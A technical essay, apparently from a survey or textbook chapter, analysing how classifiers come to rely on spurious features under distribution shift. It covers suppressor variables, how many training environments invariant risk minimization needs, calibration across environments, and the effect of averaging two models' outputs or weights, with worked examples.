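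Researchers have disagreed about which loss is better when data are limited. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (2019) found that squared error is the best choice for Gaussian classes when the numbers of features and examples are both large, and extended the result to non-Gaussian classes under an extra assumption. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, show that squared error can lose this advantage when an informative feature has non-Gaussian noise. In one simulation with 800 examples and 200 features, logistic regression did not beat least squares at its best regularisation strength, but did when they replaced the Gaussian noise in one informative feature with a random choice between +1 and −1. Their theorems assume symmetric noise, whereas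 a background that points to the wrong class one time in ten has asymmetric noise. But their result arises because squared error is insensitive to the shape of the noise, which is also true here.

This may also help explain a result from Li and colleagues, who compared LDA with logistic regression using a noiseless background that agrees with the label 90% of the time. When they raised the core noise level from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA became less accurate than logistic regression both before and after the shift. With unlimited data and a background coded as ±1, the ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.8 for LDA and from about 0.02 to 0.4 for logistic regression, so LDA ends up relying on the background twice as heavily. Their data had 1,026 features and their training sets ranged from 16 examples to thousands, so these ratios probably describe the larger sets better than the smaller ones.

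### Correlated noise

Training can also give weight to a feature that has no relation to the label. Suppose glare shifts the measurement of an animal's shape, and a second feature measures the brightness of the sky, which is the same on average for cows and camels. Brightness alone can't identify the animal, but it can help correct the shape measurement.

Suppose the core feature has mean ±1, the second feature has mean 0, and both have unit-variance noise with correlation r. If the core weight is 1, a weight w on the second feature leaves the mean score unchanged and makes its variance 1 + w² + 2rw. The variance is smallest at w = −r, where it equals 1 − r². The accuracy is then Φ(1/√(1 − r²)). For r = 0.8, this is 95.2%, compared with 84.1% for the core feature alone.

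Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) show that, for any noise levels s₁ and s₂ of the core and suppressor features, the suppressor's weight is −r s₁/s₂ times the core weight. They also show that most of the popular explanation methods they examined mark the suppressor as important, even though it is independent of the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A large weight on a feature therefore doesn't prove it is a shortcut.

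A suppressor can still fail after a shift, because the correlation between the two noise terms may change. If it changes from r to r′ while the weights stay fixed, the variance of the score becomes 1 + r² − 2rr′. In the example, accuracy falls to 78.3% if the correlation disappears and to 72.1% if it reverses to −0.8, both below the 84.1% from the core feature alone. The suppressor helps only while r′ is more than half of r, which is 0.4 here. Checking each feature separately for a changed relation to the label would not reveal the problem, because the suppressor is unrelated to the label both before and after the shift.

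If a spurious feature predicts the label and also shares noise with the core feature, the two effects combine. The least-squares ratio becomes

w_s/w_c = (mσ_c² − rσ_cσ_s) / (1 + σ_s² − m² − mrσ_cσ_s).

With m = 0.8 and both noise variances equal to 1, the ratio is 0.74 at r = −0.5, 0.59 at r = 0 and 0.31 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.8 it is exactly zero. The background still predicts the label there, but the positive weight it would get as a predictor cancels the negative weight it would get as a suppressor. For higher r the weight is negative, so grass lowers the classifier's score for "cow" even though most cows stand on grass.

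### Where the error after a shift comes from

Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, split the error after a shift into three parts. They study regression, so their label is a Gaussian number with variance 1 instead of a class. The core feature is the label plus noise of variance σ_c². The spurious feature, scaled here to variance 1, has correlation m with the label in training and m′ afterwards. Without regularisation, the learned weights have the ratio mσ_c²/(1 − m²), the same as in the classification model with a noiseless background. The average squared error after the shift is

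(1 − w_c − m′w_s)² + w_c²σ_c² + w_s²(1 − m′²).

The first term is the core bias, the error from giving the core feature too little or too much weight for the new data. The second is the noise that enters through the core feature. The third is the spurious variance, which comes from the part of the spurious feature unrelated to the label.

With σ_c² = 1 and m = 0.8, the learned weights are w_c = 0.26 and w_s = 0.59, and the terms are:

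| Correlation m′ | Core bias | Core noise | Spurious variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| −0.8 | 1.45 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 1.65 |

A predictor fitted to the core feature alone has an error of 0.5 in every row, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1. When the correlation vanishes, the learned predictor is barely better than always predicting zero. About two thirds of the increase comes from the core bias. During training, the spurious feature accounted for much of the prediction, so the core weight was only 0.26, while the best value without the spurious feature is 0.5. Removing the spurious feature after training would eliminate the third term but not this bias.

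The split is only a rough guide to classification accuracy. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of the weights, so a core weight that is too small does not lower it by itself. In a classifier with these two features, removing the spurious one after training would restore the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the core feature.

Yao and colleagues also include a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. In the least-squares equations for the two-class model, the penalty adds λ to both 1 + σ_c² and 1 + σ_s², so it acts like extra noise in both features:

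w_s/w_c = m(σ_c² + λ) / (1 + σ_s² + λ − m²).

With a penalty, the spurious feature can therefore get nonzero weight even when the core feature is noiseless. When m = 0.8 and both noise variances are 0.01, a penalty of λ = 0.1 raises the ratio of spurious to core weight from 0.022 to 0.19. When σ_c² = 1 and σ_s² = 0.01, the same penalty lowers the ratio from 2.16 to 1.87. The ratio approaches m in both cases as λ grows, because a large penalty makes each weight proportional to that feature's own correlation with the label, regardless of what the other feature explains.

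The data's covariance also matters when there are many features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that reliance on a block of spurious features depends on the strength of the penalty, the block's covariance and the part of that covariance that the core features cannot explain. The scale of the features matters too. Yao and colleagues prove that shrinking the spurious feature before training lowers the error at m′ = 0, but only if λ is above zero.

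## How many training environments it takes to rule out spurious features

Training data from a single source cannot show which features are core, because a spurious feature that predicts the label there looks just like a core feature. Data from several sources can reveal more, since a spurious feature may predict the label well in one source and badly in another. A training environment is a set of data with its own spurious means. In environment e, the n_s spurious features have noise level σ_e and means y × μ_e, where y is the label and μ_e is a list of n_s numbers. A feature whose entry in μ_e is zero does not predict the label in that environment.

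### What invariant risk minimization looks for

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a training method (IRM) based on this idea. IRM searches for a representation (a set of features computed from the input) for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Among the representations that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the lowest average training loss.

A regression example in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) shows why the test might work. The first feature, x₁, has variance e² in environment e. The target is x₁ plus noise of variance e², and the second feature, x₂, is the target plus noise of variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting the target from x₁ alone is 1 in every environment. For x₂ alone it is 2e²/(2e² + 1), which is 0.67 at e = 1 and 0.89 at e = 2, so x₂ fails the test.

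However, a combination of several spurious features can pass the test. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for unlimited data from E environments, where the learner knows which environment each example comes from and the input is an invertible linear mixture of core and spurious features. If E is at most n_s and the lists μ_e are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then some representation uses spurious features, passes the test in all E environments, and has both a lower error rate and a lower logistic loss than the core features alone. IRM therefore selects this representation over the core features alone.

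The proof comes down to counting equations. Give the spurious features weights p, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. In environment e, the combination p·x_s has mean y(p·μ_e) and variance σ_e², so the log-odds of "cow" given its value is that value times 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². The best weight on the combination is the same everywhere if, for some constant c,

p·μ_e = cσ_e² in every environment e.

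Each environment contributes one linear equation in n_s + 1 unknowns, the n_s weights and c, so E ≤ n_s equations always have a non-zero solution. Linear independence ensures that one of the solutions has c > 0, so the combination predicts the label. Adding this combination to the core features doesn't change their best weights, because the noise terms are independent.

### Two environments and three spurious features

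Suppose there is one core feature with mean 1, three spurious features, and noise level 1 throughout. The spurious means are (1, 0, 1) in the first environment and (0, 1, 1) in the second. Since the noise is equal, the spurious weights only need to give the same mean in both:

p₁ + p₃ = p₂ + p₃, so p₁ = p₂.

Any weights of the form (a, a, b) satisfy this. The most predictive are proportional to (1, 1, 2), which give a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √6 in both environments. Using this combination alone gives an accuracy of Φ(1.22) = 89.0%, compared with 84.1% for the core feature alone. A classifier that ignores the core feature can therefore pass the test and have a lower error than one that uses only the core feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

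The best classifier that passes the test gives the core feature weight 1 and the spurious features weights ½, ½ and 1. Its score has mean 2.5 and variance 2.5 in both environments, so its accuracy is Φ(√2.5) = 94.3%. In a new environment with spurious means (1, 0, −1), the mean falls to 0.5 and the accuracy to 62.4%.

The table adds environments one at a time. The third has spurious means (1, 1, 0) and the fourth has (1, 0, −1). The last column reverses the spurious means of the first environment.

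| Training environments | Spurious weights that pass the test | Best accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 95.8% | 28.2% |
| 2 | (a, a, b) | 94.3% | 37.6% |
| 3 | (a, a, a) | 93.7% | 41.4% |
| 4 | none except zero | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The second and third environments each remove one degree of freedom but barely improve accuracy after the reversal. The classifier is safe from the reversal only once no degrees of freedom remain.

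Rosenfeld and colleagues observed a similar jump in an experiment with three core and six spurious features. Core features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and all the features gave 99.8% before the shift. With up to six environments, IRM generally did about as badly after a reversal as ordinary training on the pooled data. With more than six, it came close to the core-only classifier, though six were enough in some runs. Training was unstable, and IRM often ended up with the same solution as ordinary training unless they tuned the penalty strength and learning rate carefully.

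### When one more environment is not enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues also state the converse, that with more than n_s environments only the core features pass. Their proof requires that no μ_e is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one, and that a certain ratio of noise variances to means differs between at least two environments. With exactly n_s + 1 environments, the first condition forces this ratio to be the same in all of them, so the two conditions can't both hold.

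This gap matters when noise levels differ. For example, a spurious feature might have mean 2 and variance 3 in one environment, and mean 1 and variance 1 in another, while the core feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in both. The score 2.41x_c + x_s then has mean 4.41 and variance 8.83 in the first environment, and mean 3.41 and variance 6.83 in the second. The variance is twice the mean in both, so the score equals the log-odds and no rescaling could improve it. The classifier therefore passes the test, and its accuracies are 93.1% and 90.4%, compared with 84.1% using only the core feature. If the spurious mean in the first environment changes from 2 to −2, accuracy there drops to 55.5%.

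Two environments therefore don't always rule out even one spurious feature. With equal noise levels, n_s + 1 environments are enough if they meet the first condition. With unequal levels, n_s + 2 are enough except in coincidental cases.

These counts apply only to linear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear representation that uses only core features near the training environments but all features elsewhere. It nearly satisfies the penalised version of IRM, yet in a sufficiently different environment the resulting classifier behaves like one from ordinary training. With such representations, more training environments help only if they nearly cover the range of possible environments.

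### Calibration across environments

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 90% of the patients it gives a 0.9 probability of illness should be ill. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) suggests checking calibration separately in each environment. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a spurious feature.

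They prove that a linear classifier gives every spurious feature zero weight if it is calibrated in more than 2n_s environments in general position, a condition that fails only by coincidence. Three spurious features would thus require seven environments, compared with four in the example above. However, the theorem allows any covariance matrix for the spurious noise in each environment, while Rosenfeld and colleagues assume independent noise of equal strength. For a regression problem in which the distribution of the n_c causal features also shifts, the number of environments must exceed both n_c + 2 and n_s.

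The counting argument applies to calibration too. The two-environment classifier with 94.3% accuracy is perfectly calibrated in both environments, and so is the classifier in the unequal-noise example. Calibration has the practical advantage that researchers can measure it on any trained classifier. They also need to check accuracy, because a classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of illness is calibrated wherever that frequency is the same.

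### The information bottleneck

In some problems, IRM cannot rule out spurious features however many environments it has. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one core feature that always equals the label and one spurious feature that usually does, both coded as 0 or 1. Every classifier that weights the core feature more heavily than the spurious one makes no errors in any environment. If the loss is the error rate, all of these classifiers pass IRM's test, so adding environments cannot rule any of them out.

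Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which selects the representation with the lowest entropy among those that predict well. Entropy measures how much a quantity varies. A representation with both the core and spurious features has higher entropy than the core feature alone, so the bottleneck discards the spurious feature.

Their classification theorem doesn't require a minimum number of environments, but its other assumptions are strong:

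- The label depends only on the core features, apart from random flips at a fixed rate.
- The core features are bounded, a gap separates the two classes, and new environments contain no core values outside the range seen in training.
- The spurious features are a linear function of the core features plus bounded noise.

Gaussian features violate the second assumption because they are unbounded and the classes overlap. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that without the restriction on new core values, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every new environment. For linear regression where the core features carry only part of the information about the target, they combine the bottleneck with IRM and require more than twice as many environments as input dimensions.

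Their experiments use artificial problems from *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021). In one problem, the core features determine the label. With three environments, ordinary training had an error of 42% and IRM 45%, while the bottleneck reduced the error to zero with or without IRM. In another problem, the core features are only partly informative, and every method had an error near 48% with three environments. With six, the error was 14% for IRM, 19% for IRM with the bottleneck and 33% for ordinary training. The bottleneck therefore solves a different problem from the one in the Gaussian model, where the difficulty is too few environments.

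### Algorithms that need fewer environments

IRM uses only part of the information in the data. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the distribution of one class across environments. The average cow differs between environments only in its spurious features, so the paper's first algorithm, ISR-Mean, finds the directions in which the averages differ and removes them. It needs n_s + 1 environments whose means meet the first condition above, but it places no condition on the noise. It would therefore solve the unequal-noise example on which IRM fails. With only the first two environments of the three-feature example, it would fail because the third spurious feature has mean 1 in both, as the core feature does.

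The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares variances and needs only two environments. It assumes that all spurious features have the same noise variance within an environment and that this variance differs between the two environments. Subtracting one environment's within-class covariance matrix from the other's then leaves zero in the core directions and a non-zero value in every spurious direction. If the two variances are close, sampling error can hide the difference. In the three-feature example they are equal, so ISR-Cov could not distinguish the spurious features from the core ones.

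Having more classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. For k classes, Wang and colleagues need n_s/k environments, rounded up, plus one, provided that the classes' spurious means don't repeat the same information. Three classes and three spurious features would require two environments. The second class doesn't reduce the number in the two-class model with means ±μ_e, because the camels' means are the cows' means with the signs changed.

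Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, reduce the number of environments needed to one that grows logarithmically with n_s. They assume that random variation affects the whole covariance matrix of the spurious features in each environment. In each round, their algorithm takes a new group of environments and keeps the largest set of directions in which the within-class distributions match. A spurious direction might match by chance in one group but is unlikely to match again in the next. They prove that, under the same assumption, IRM can still fail with n_s or fewer environments. They also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but call it "extremely brittle".

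These counts assume unlimited data, so even a tiny difference between two environments is as useful as a large one. With finite data, similar environments add little. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that under certain conditions the sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the separation between environments, so halving the separation quadruples the sample size. In their simulations, increasing the separation from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of core features identified correctly from 20% to 100%. They also show that, if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm can find the core direction in some datasets that contain enough information to identify it, even with only two environments.

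### Worst case or average case

The guarantees above cover every possible environment, but a user may never encounter one that reverses all the spurious means. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey et al., 2022) argues that worst-case methods tend to be overly conservative for this reason. *Invariant Risk Minimization* calls its own environment count "pessimistic" and reports that two environments were often enough in experiments.

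But an average-case claim needs a stated distribution of new environments. Suppose that a share r of them reverse the spurious means and the rest resemble the training environments. The two-environment classifier from the example then has an average accuracy of

(1 − r) × 94.3% + r × 37.6%,

which exceeds the core-only 84.1% when r is below 0.18. Its failure in the worst case is compatible with good average performance. Without a value for r, though, the average is undefined.

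As a compromise, Eastwood and colleagues propose optimising the performance that a classifier achieves in a chosen share of environments. If r = 0.1, the two-environment classifier reaches 94.3% accuracy in nine environments out of ten, but a user who needs a guarantee for 95% of environments can count on only 37.6%. Their approach assumes that training and test environments come from the same distribution, and it needs many training environments to estimate performance in the chosen share precisely. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork (2025) also assumes randomly sampled environments, but asks how many are needed for reasonable performance on every environment in a given family. The answer depends on a measure of how complex the classifiers are relative to that family.

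Worst-case guarantees also assume that the core features stay the same. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that most theory in this field assumes unrealistically many or diverse environments, and that this helps explain why the field's methods often fail to beat ordinary training.

Estimating r can take more environments than removing the shortcut. If r were 0.18, two randomly chosen training environments would both be free of reversals 67% of the time, so finding no reversals in two environments is weak evidence that they are rare. The probability of finding none would fall below 5% only with at least 16 environments, whereas four suitable environments eliminated all three spurious features in the example.

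## Combining two models whose features overlap

Ruling out spurious features requires data from several environments, but many datasets come from only one. Combining two separately trained models requires no information about environments. The combined model still uses spurious features, but each one has less influence on its predictions if the two models rely on different ones. The benefit depends on the overlap (the core and spurious features that both models use) and on whether we average the models' outputs or their weights.

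### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

Lin and colleagues split each model into two parts. The first, Φ, has a 1 for each feature the model uses and a 0 for each feature it ignores, and it adds up the selected features. The second, w, is a linear classifier that turns this sum into a score for each class.

In this model, a feature is a vector with one typical pattern per class, such as floor, grass or sand for the background. Patterns for different features or different classes are orthogonal. With unlimited training data, the classifier's weights for a class are the sum of the selected features' patterns for that class. A class's score is therefore the number of selected features that show its pattern. The noise is so small that it matters only when scores are tied.

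For two models A and B and an input x, the two ways to combine them are

averaged outputs = ½[w_A·(xΦ_A) + w_B·(xΦ_B)]

averaged weights = ¼(w_A + w_B)·(x(Φ_A + Φ_B)).

The factors ½ and ¼ don't affect which class gets the highest score. A feature that only one model uses gets one vote under both methods, because its pattern appears once in the classifier and its products with all other patterns are zero. A shared feature gets 2 votes when we average outputs, one from each model. When we average weights, it appears twice in Φ_A + Φ_B and its pattern appears twice in w_A + w_B, so it gets 2 × 2 = 4 votes.

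For a classifier with a single set of weights, like those in the earlier sections, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs, since ½(w_A + w_B)·x is the average of w_A·x and w_B·x. The two methods differ only when a model multiplies one set of trained weights by another, as networks with several layers do. Lin and colleagues analyse two-layer networks whose weights have changed only slightly from a common starting point during training. Apart from a small error, the two methods then differ only in the product of the changes to the two layers, which has the same form as the two-part model.

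### Two models with no shared features

Suppose each model uses 2 core and 3 spurious features, with no overlap between the models. There are three classes, and after the shift each spurious feature is redrawn with probability p, so it shows the pattern of each wrong class with probability u = p/3. At p = 0.9, u is 0.3, and the feature shows the true class's pattern with probability 0.4.

Each model alone has an accuracy of 1 − 5p³/27, as calculated earlier, which is 86.5% at p = 0.9. Proposition 1 in the paper gives 1 − p³/9, or 91.9%, but its proof and the simulations both support the lower figure.

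The combined model has four core votes, which always go to the true class, and six spurious votes. It can fail in four ways:

| Spurious votes | Result | Probability | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six for one wrong class | loses 4–6 | 2u⁶ | 0.15% |
| Five for one wrong class, one for the other | loses 4–5 | 12u⁶ | 0.87% |
| Five for one wrong class, one for the true class | ties 5–5 | 12u⁵(1 − 2u) | 1.17% |
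| Four for one wrong class, two for the other | ties 4–4 | 30u⁶ | 2.19% |

Noise decides half of the ties wrongly, so the total error is 6u⁵ + 17u⁶ and

accuracy of the combination = 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729.

At p = 0.9 this is 97.3%, so combining the models cuts the error rate from 13.5% to 2.7%.

Combining the models helps because it doubles the core votes as well as adding spurious features. The core votes always agree with each other, while the spurious votes usually scatter over several classes. A single model that gave one vote each to 2 core features and all 6 spurious ones would be only 80.6% accurate, less than either original model.

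### How two wrong models can give a right answer

Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a dog that has brown fur and stands on grass. In their training data, brown fur goes with camels and grass with cows. One model uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | cow |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | camel |
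| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | dog |

Both models are wrong, but they favour different wrong classes. Averaging halves each of the misleading scores and leaves the score for "dog" unchanged.

With only two classes, averaging weights can correctly classify an input that both models get wrong, but averaging outputs cannot, because both models give the same wrong class the higher score. Suppose the models share three core features and each has four spurious features of its own, all of which point to the wrong class. Each model gives the true class three votes and the wrong class four, so averaging their outputs leaves the true class behind, 6 votes to 8. With averaged weights, each shared core feature has four votes and each spurious feature has one, so the true class wins 12 to 8.

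### The general formulas

With many features, listing every combination of votes becomes impractical, and a Gaussian approximation is easier. Call the true class's votes minus a given wrong class's votes the lead over that class. A core feature adds 1 to every lead. A spurious feature adds +1 if it shows the true class, −1 if it shows that wrong class and 0 if it shows the third class. Its average contribution is

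(1 − 2p/3) − p/3 = 1 − p,

and the variance of its contribution is p(5 − 3p)/3.

A feature with c votes has an average contribution c times as large, and a variance c² times as large, as a feature with one vote. Let t be the average lead divided by the square root of the sum of c² over all spurious features. The accuracy is approximately F_p(t), the probability that the leads over both wrong classes are positive. For a given p, F_p(t) increases with t. For a single model with n_c core and n_s spurious features, t = [(1 − p)n_s + n_c]/√n_s.

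For two models, let N_c be the number of core features in model A plus the number in model B, and define N_s in the same way for spurious features. These totals count shared features twice. Let n_co and n_so be the numbers of shared core and shared spurious features. The combination then has N_s − 2n_so spurious features that only one model uses and n_so that both use. The sum of squared votes is

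- for averaged outputs, (N_s − 2n_so) × 1² + n_so × 2² = N_s + 2n_so
- for averaged weights, (N_s − 2n_so) × 1² + n_so × 4² = N_s + 14n_so.

Adding up the average contributions in the same way gives the general formulas:

accuracy with averaged outputs ≈ F_p([(1 − p)N_s + N_c] / √(N_s + 2n_so))

accuracy with averaged weights ≈ F_p([(1 − p)(N_s + 2n_so) + N_c + 2n_co] / √(N_s + 14n_so)).

With no overlap, the two formulas are the same, and for two models of equal size t is √2 times its value for one model. When outputs are averaged, shared spurious features lower accuracy, but shared core features have no effect because n_co does not appear in that formula. This requires negligible noise. With noisier features, a shared core feature would add the same noise to both models, so averaging could not reduce it.

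Lin and colleagues simulated four pairs of models at p = 0.9 and σ = 0.01. They ran each case 1,000 times, with 20,000 training and 10,000 test examples:

| Model A (core, spurious) | Model B (core, spurious) | Shared (core, spurious) | A alone | B alone | Averaged outputs | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 86.6% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
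| 5, 20 | 4, 20 | 0, 0 | 94.0% | 89.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 5, 20 | 5, 20 | 4, 1 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Their theoretical values for the combined models are all within 0.7 percentage points of these results. The simulated data follow the theory's assumptions, so this agreement supports the calculations but doesn't show how well the theory describes real data.

### One shared feature of each kind

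In the second pair in the table, each model has 2 core and 3 spurious features, and the models share one of each. The four unshared spurious features have one vote each. The shared spurious feature has two votes when the outputs are averaged and four when the weights are averaged.

The core features have 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 votes with averaged outputs and 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 with averaged weights. If the shared spurious feature points to a wrong class, it gives that class 2 votes with averaged outputs and 4 with averaged weights. The true class then leads that class by 2 votes under either method, before counting the other four features, so the two methods fail on the same combinations of votes in this case.

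They differ when the four unshared spurious features all point to one wrong class and the shared one points to the other. With averaged outputs, the true class then ties 4–4. With averaged weights, it wins 6–4. This happens with probability 2u⁵, and noise decides half of the ties wrongly, so averaging outputs has an extra error of u⁵ = p⁵/243. The full count gives

averaged outputs: 1 − 4p⁴/81 − p⁵/27

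averaged weights: 1 − 4p⁴/81 − 8p⁵/243.

At p = 0.9 these are 94.6% and 94.8%. Proposition 5 swaps the two results, but the paper's proof matches the count, and averaged weights also do slightly better in its simulations.

The same method of counting shows how strongly the result depends on which features the models share. In every row below, each model has 2 core and 3 spurious features and p is 0.9:

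| Shared features | Averaged outputs | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Both core, no spurious | 97.3% | 100% |
| One core, one spurious | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| No core, all three spurious | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| All five | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Averaging weights amplifies the features that the models share. If they share only core features, the true class has eight core votes against at most six spurious ones, so it always wins. If they share only spurious features, there are twelve spurious votes against four core votes, and the combination is 19 points less accurate than either model alone. Averaging outputs is safer in these examples because its accuracy never falls below that of a single model.

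The general formulas rank the two methods wrongly when the models share one feature of each kind. They give t = 4.6/√8 = 1.63 for averaged outputs and t = 6.8/√20 = 1.52 for averaged weights, which would make averaged outputs better. The formulas use a Gaussian approximation that assumes many features, but here a single feature accounts for 16 of the 20 units of squared votes. Its contribution can take only three values, so a Gaussian describes it poorly.

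### When averaging weights is better

For larger models, the formulas should give a usable condition. Take two models of equal size, and let h_c = n_co/n_c and h_s = n_so/n_s be the fractions of core and spurious features that they share. Dividing the value of t for averaged weights by the value for averaged outputs shows that averaged weights are better when

1 + [(1 − p)n_s h_s + n_c h_c] / [(1 − p)n_s + n_c] > √((1 + 7h_s)/(1 + h_s)).

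For small overlaps, the right-hand side is approximately 1 + 3h_s. Rearranging then gives

h_c/h_s > 3 + 2(1 − p)n_s/n_c.

Proposition 6 in Lin and colleagues' paper gives a different threshold, 3(1 − p)n_s/n_c, and presents it as a direct consequence of the general formulas. It does not follow from them. At p = 1 the printed threshold is zero, so sharing any core features at all would make averaged weights better. Take n_c = 10, n_s = 20 and an overlap of 10% in both kinds, which means one shared core feature and two shared spurious ones. The general formulas give

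averaged weights: t = 22/√68 = 2.67

averaged outputs: t = 20/√44 = 3.02.

Averaging outputs is therefore better, so the printed condition is wrong. Counting votes directly gives the same order, with error rates of about 0.02% for averaged outputs and 0.05% for averaged weights, though the difference is tiny in practice. With two shared spurious features, the models would need to share at least three core features for averaged weights to have the larger t.

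At p = 0.9, the printed threshold for these models is 0.6 and the corrected one is 3.4. The printed condition is too lenient whenever (1 − p)n_s < 3n_c. It gives the right answer for the small models with one shared feature of each kind, where the corrected condition fails, but only because the underlying Gaussian approximation is inaccurate there.

The correction matters for a puzzle Lin and colleagues want to explain. *Model soups* (2022) found that, on the original test data, averaging the outputs of image models worked better than averaging their weights, but it worked worse after a distribution shift. Lin and colleagues suggest that two models share a larger fraction of their core features than of their spurious ones, because there are few core features to choose from and many spurious ones. They call this a conjecture and offer only preliminary evidence from image models.

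Under the corrected condition, the fraction of shared core features must be more than three times the fraction of shared spurious ones, not just somewhat larger. That is still plausible if there are very many spurious features. In the last row of the simulations, the models share 80% of their core features and 5% of their spurious ones. This ratio of 16 is well above the threshold of 3.8, and averaged weights are indeed better.

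Other explanations do not distinguish core from spurious features. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes a common one, that averaging weights moves a model to a flatter region of the loss, where a small change in the data does less harm. Lin and colleagues object that analyses based on flatness fail to explain many experimental results.

*Model soups* approximates the difference in loss between averaging weights and averaging outputs with two terms. One favours averaged weights when the loss curves upwards along the line between the models. The other always favours averaged outputs, but is small if the models are similar or the weight-averaged model makes confident predictions. Both this approximation and the account based on overlap could be true, since the approximation describes the shape of the loss and not the features that produce it.

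### A weaker partner

Combining models can also make the better one worse. Without overlap, let m_A and m_B be the average leads of the two models, so that m = (1 − p)n_s + n_c for each. The combination has a larger t than model A alone when

(m_A + m_B)/√(n_sA + n_sB) > m_A/√n_sA,

which we can rewrite as

m_B/m_A > √(1 + n_sB/n_sA) − 1.

If both models use the same number of spurious features, the right-hand side is 0.41, so the partner's average lead must be at least 41% of the better model's.

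Lin and colleagues consider a model with 5 core and 20 spurious features at p = 0.9, which has an average lead of 7. A partner with 20 other spurious features and no core features has an average lead of 2, which is too small to help. Combining the two models lowers t from 1.57 to 1.42 and the approximate accuracy from 94.8% to 92.5%. If the partner also has one core feature, its lead is 3 and the combined model's accuracy is slightly higher than the first model's, at 95.0%, even though the partner alone would be only about 68% accurate.

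A model can therefore be much worse than its partner after the shift and still improve the combination. In another of the paper's examples, meant to resemble a pretrained model and a fine-tuned version of it, the pretrained model has 2 core and 4 spurious features and the fine-tuned one has 1 core and 6 spurious. The value of t is 1.20 for the pretrained model, 0.65 for the fine-tuned one and 1.27 for the combination. The paper gives 0.97 instead of 0.65, but the conclusion is the same with either number.

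### An overconfident partner

So far each model's votes have had equal weight. Multiplying both parts of model B, Φ_B and w_B, by a number λ greater than 1 multiplies all its scores by λ². The predictions B makes on its own stay the same, but it becomes more confident. In the example without overlap, each of B's features then has λ² votes in the combination, while each of A's features has one.

Once λ exceeds √5, model A can no longer correct B's clear errors. When all three of B's spurious features point to the same wrong class, the true class trails by λ² votes in B. The most that A can contribute is a lead of five, if all its features point to the true class. Model A then matters only when B has a tie. The accuracy becomes

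1 − 2p³/27 − 5p⁶/243,

where the first loss comes from B's clear errors and the second from ties that A fails to resolve correctly. At p = 0.9 this is 93.5%, compared with 97.3% for equally confident models and 86.5% for either model alone. The combination is still useful, but it has lost more than a third of its gain. If λ is so large that B's amplified noise outweighs A's votes, A cannot resolve the ties either, and the accuracy falls back to 86.5%.

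In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) study the same problem for a robust model and a standard model that relies on spurious features. They prove that adding the two models' scores gives the best accuracy of any combination on data from before the shift if both models are calibrated, the classes are equally common and the two outputs are independent within each class. If both models are overconfident by the same factor, the sum's predictions don't change. If only one model is overconfident, it can dominate the sum.

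In the earlier two-class example with noise level 2, if the robust model uses the four core features and the standard model uses the five spurious ones, their ID accuracies are 84.1% and 86.8%. If both models are calibrated, adding their scores gives the equal-weight classifier, which has an ID accuracy of 93.3%. If the standard model's scores are ten times too large, the combination's ID accuracy is only 88.5%. When all the spurious features reverse, the calibrated combination has an accuracy of 43.4% and the unbalanced one 15.3%.

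Calibration therefore doesn't protect the combination when spurious features reverse. Kumar and colleagues also conclude that the combination is then better than the standard model but worse than the robust one. When the spurious features are missing, they assume that the standard model's score is exactly zero, so the combination matches the robust model, which would give 84.1% accuracy in the Gaussian example. If the features instead lose their link to the label but keep their noise, the combination's accuracy is 74.8%.

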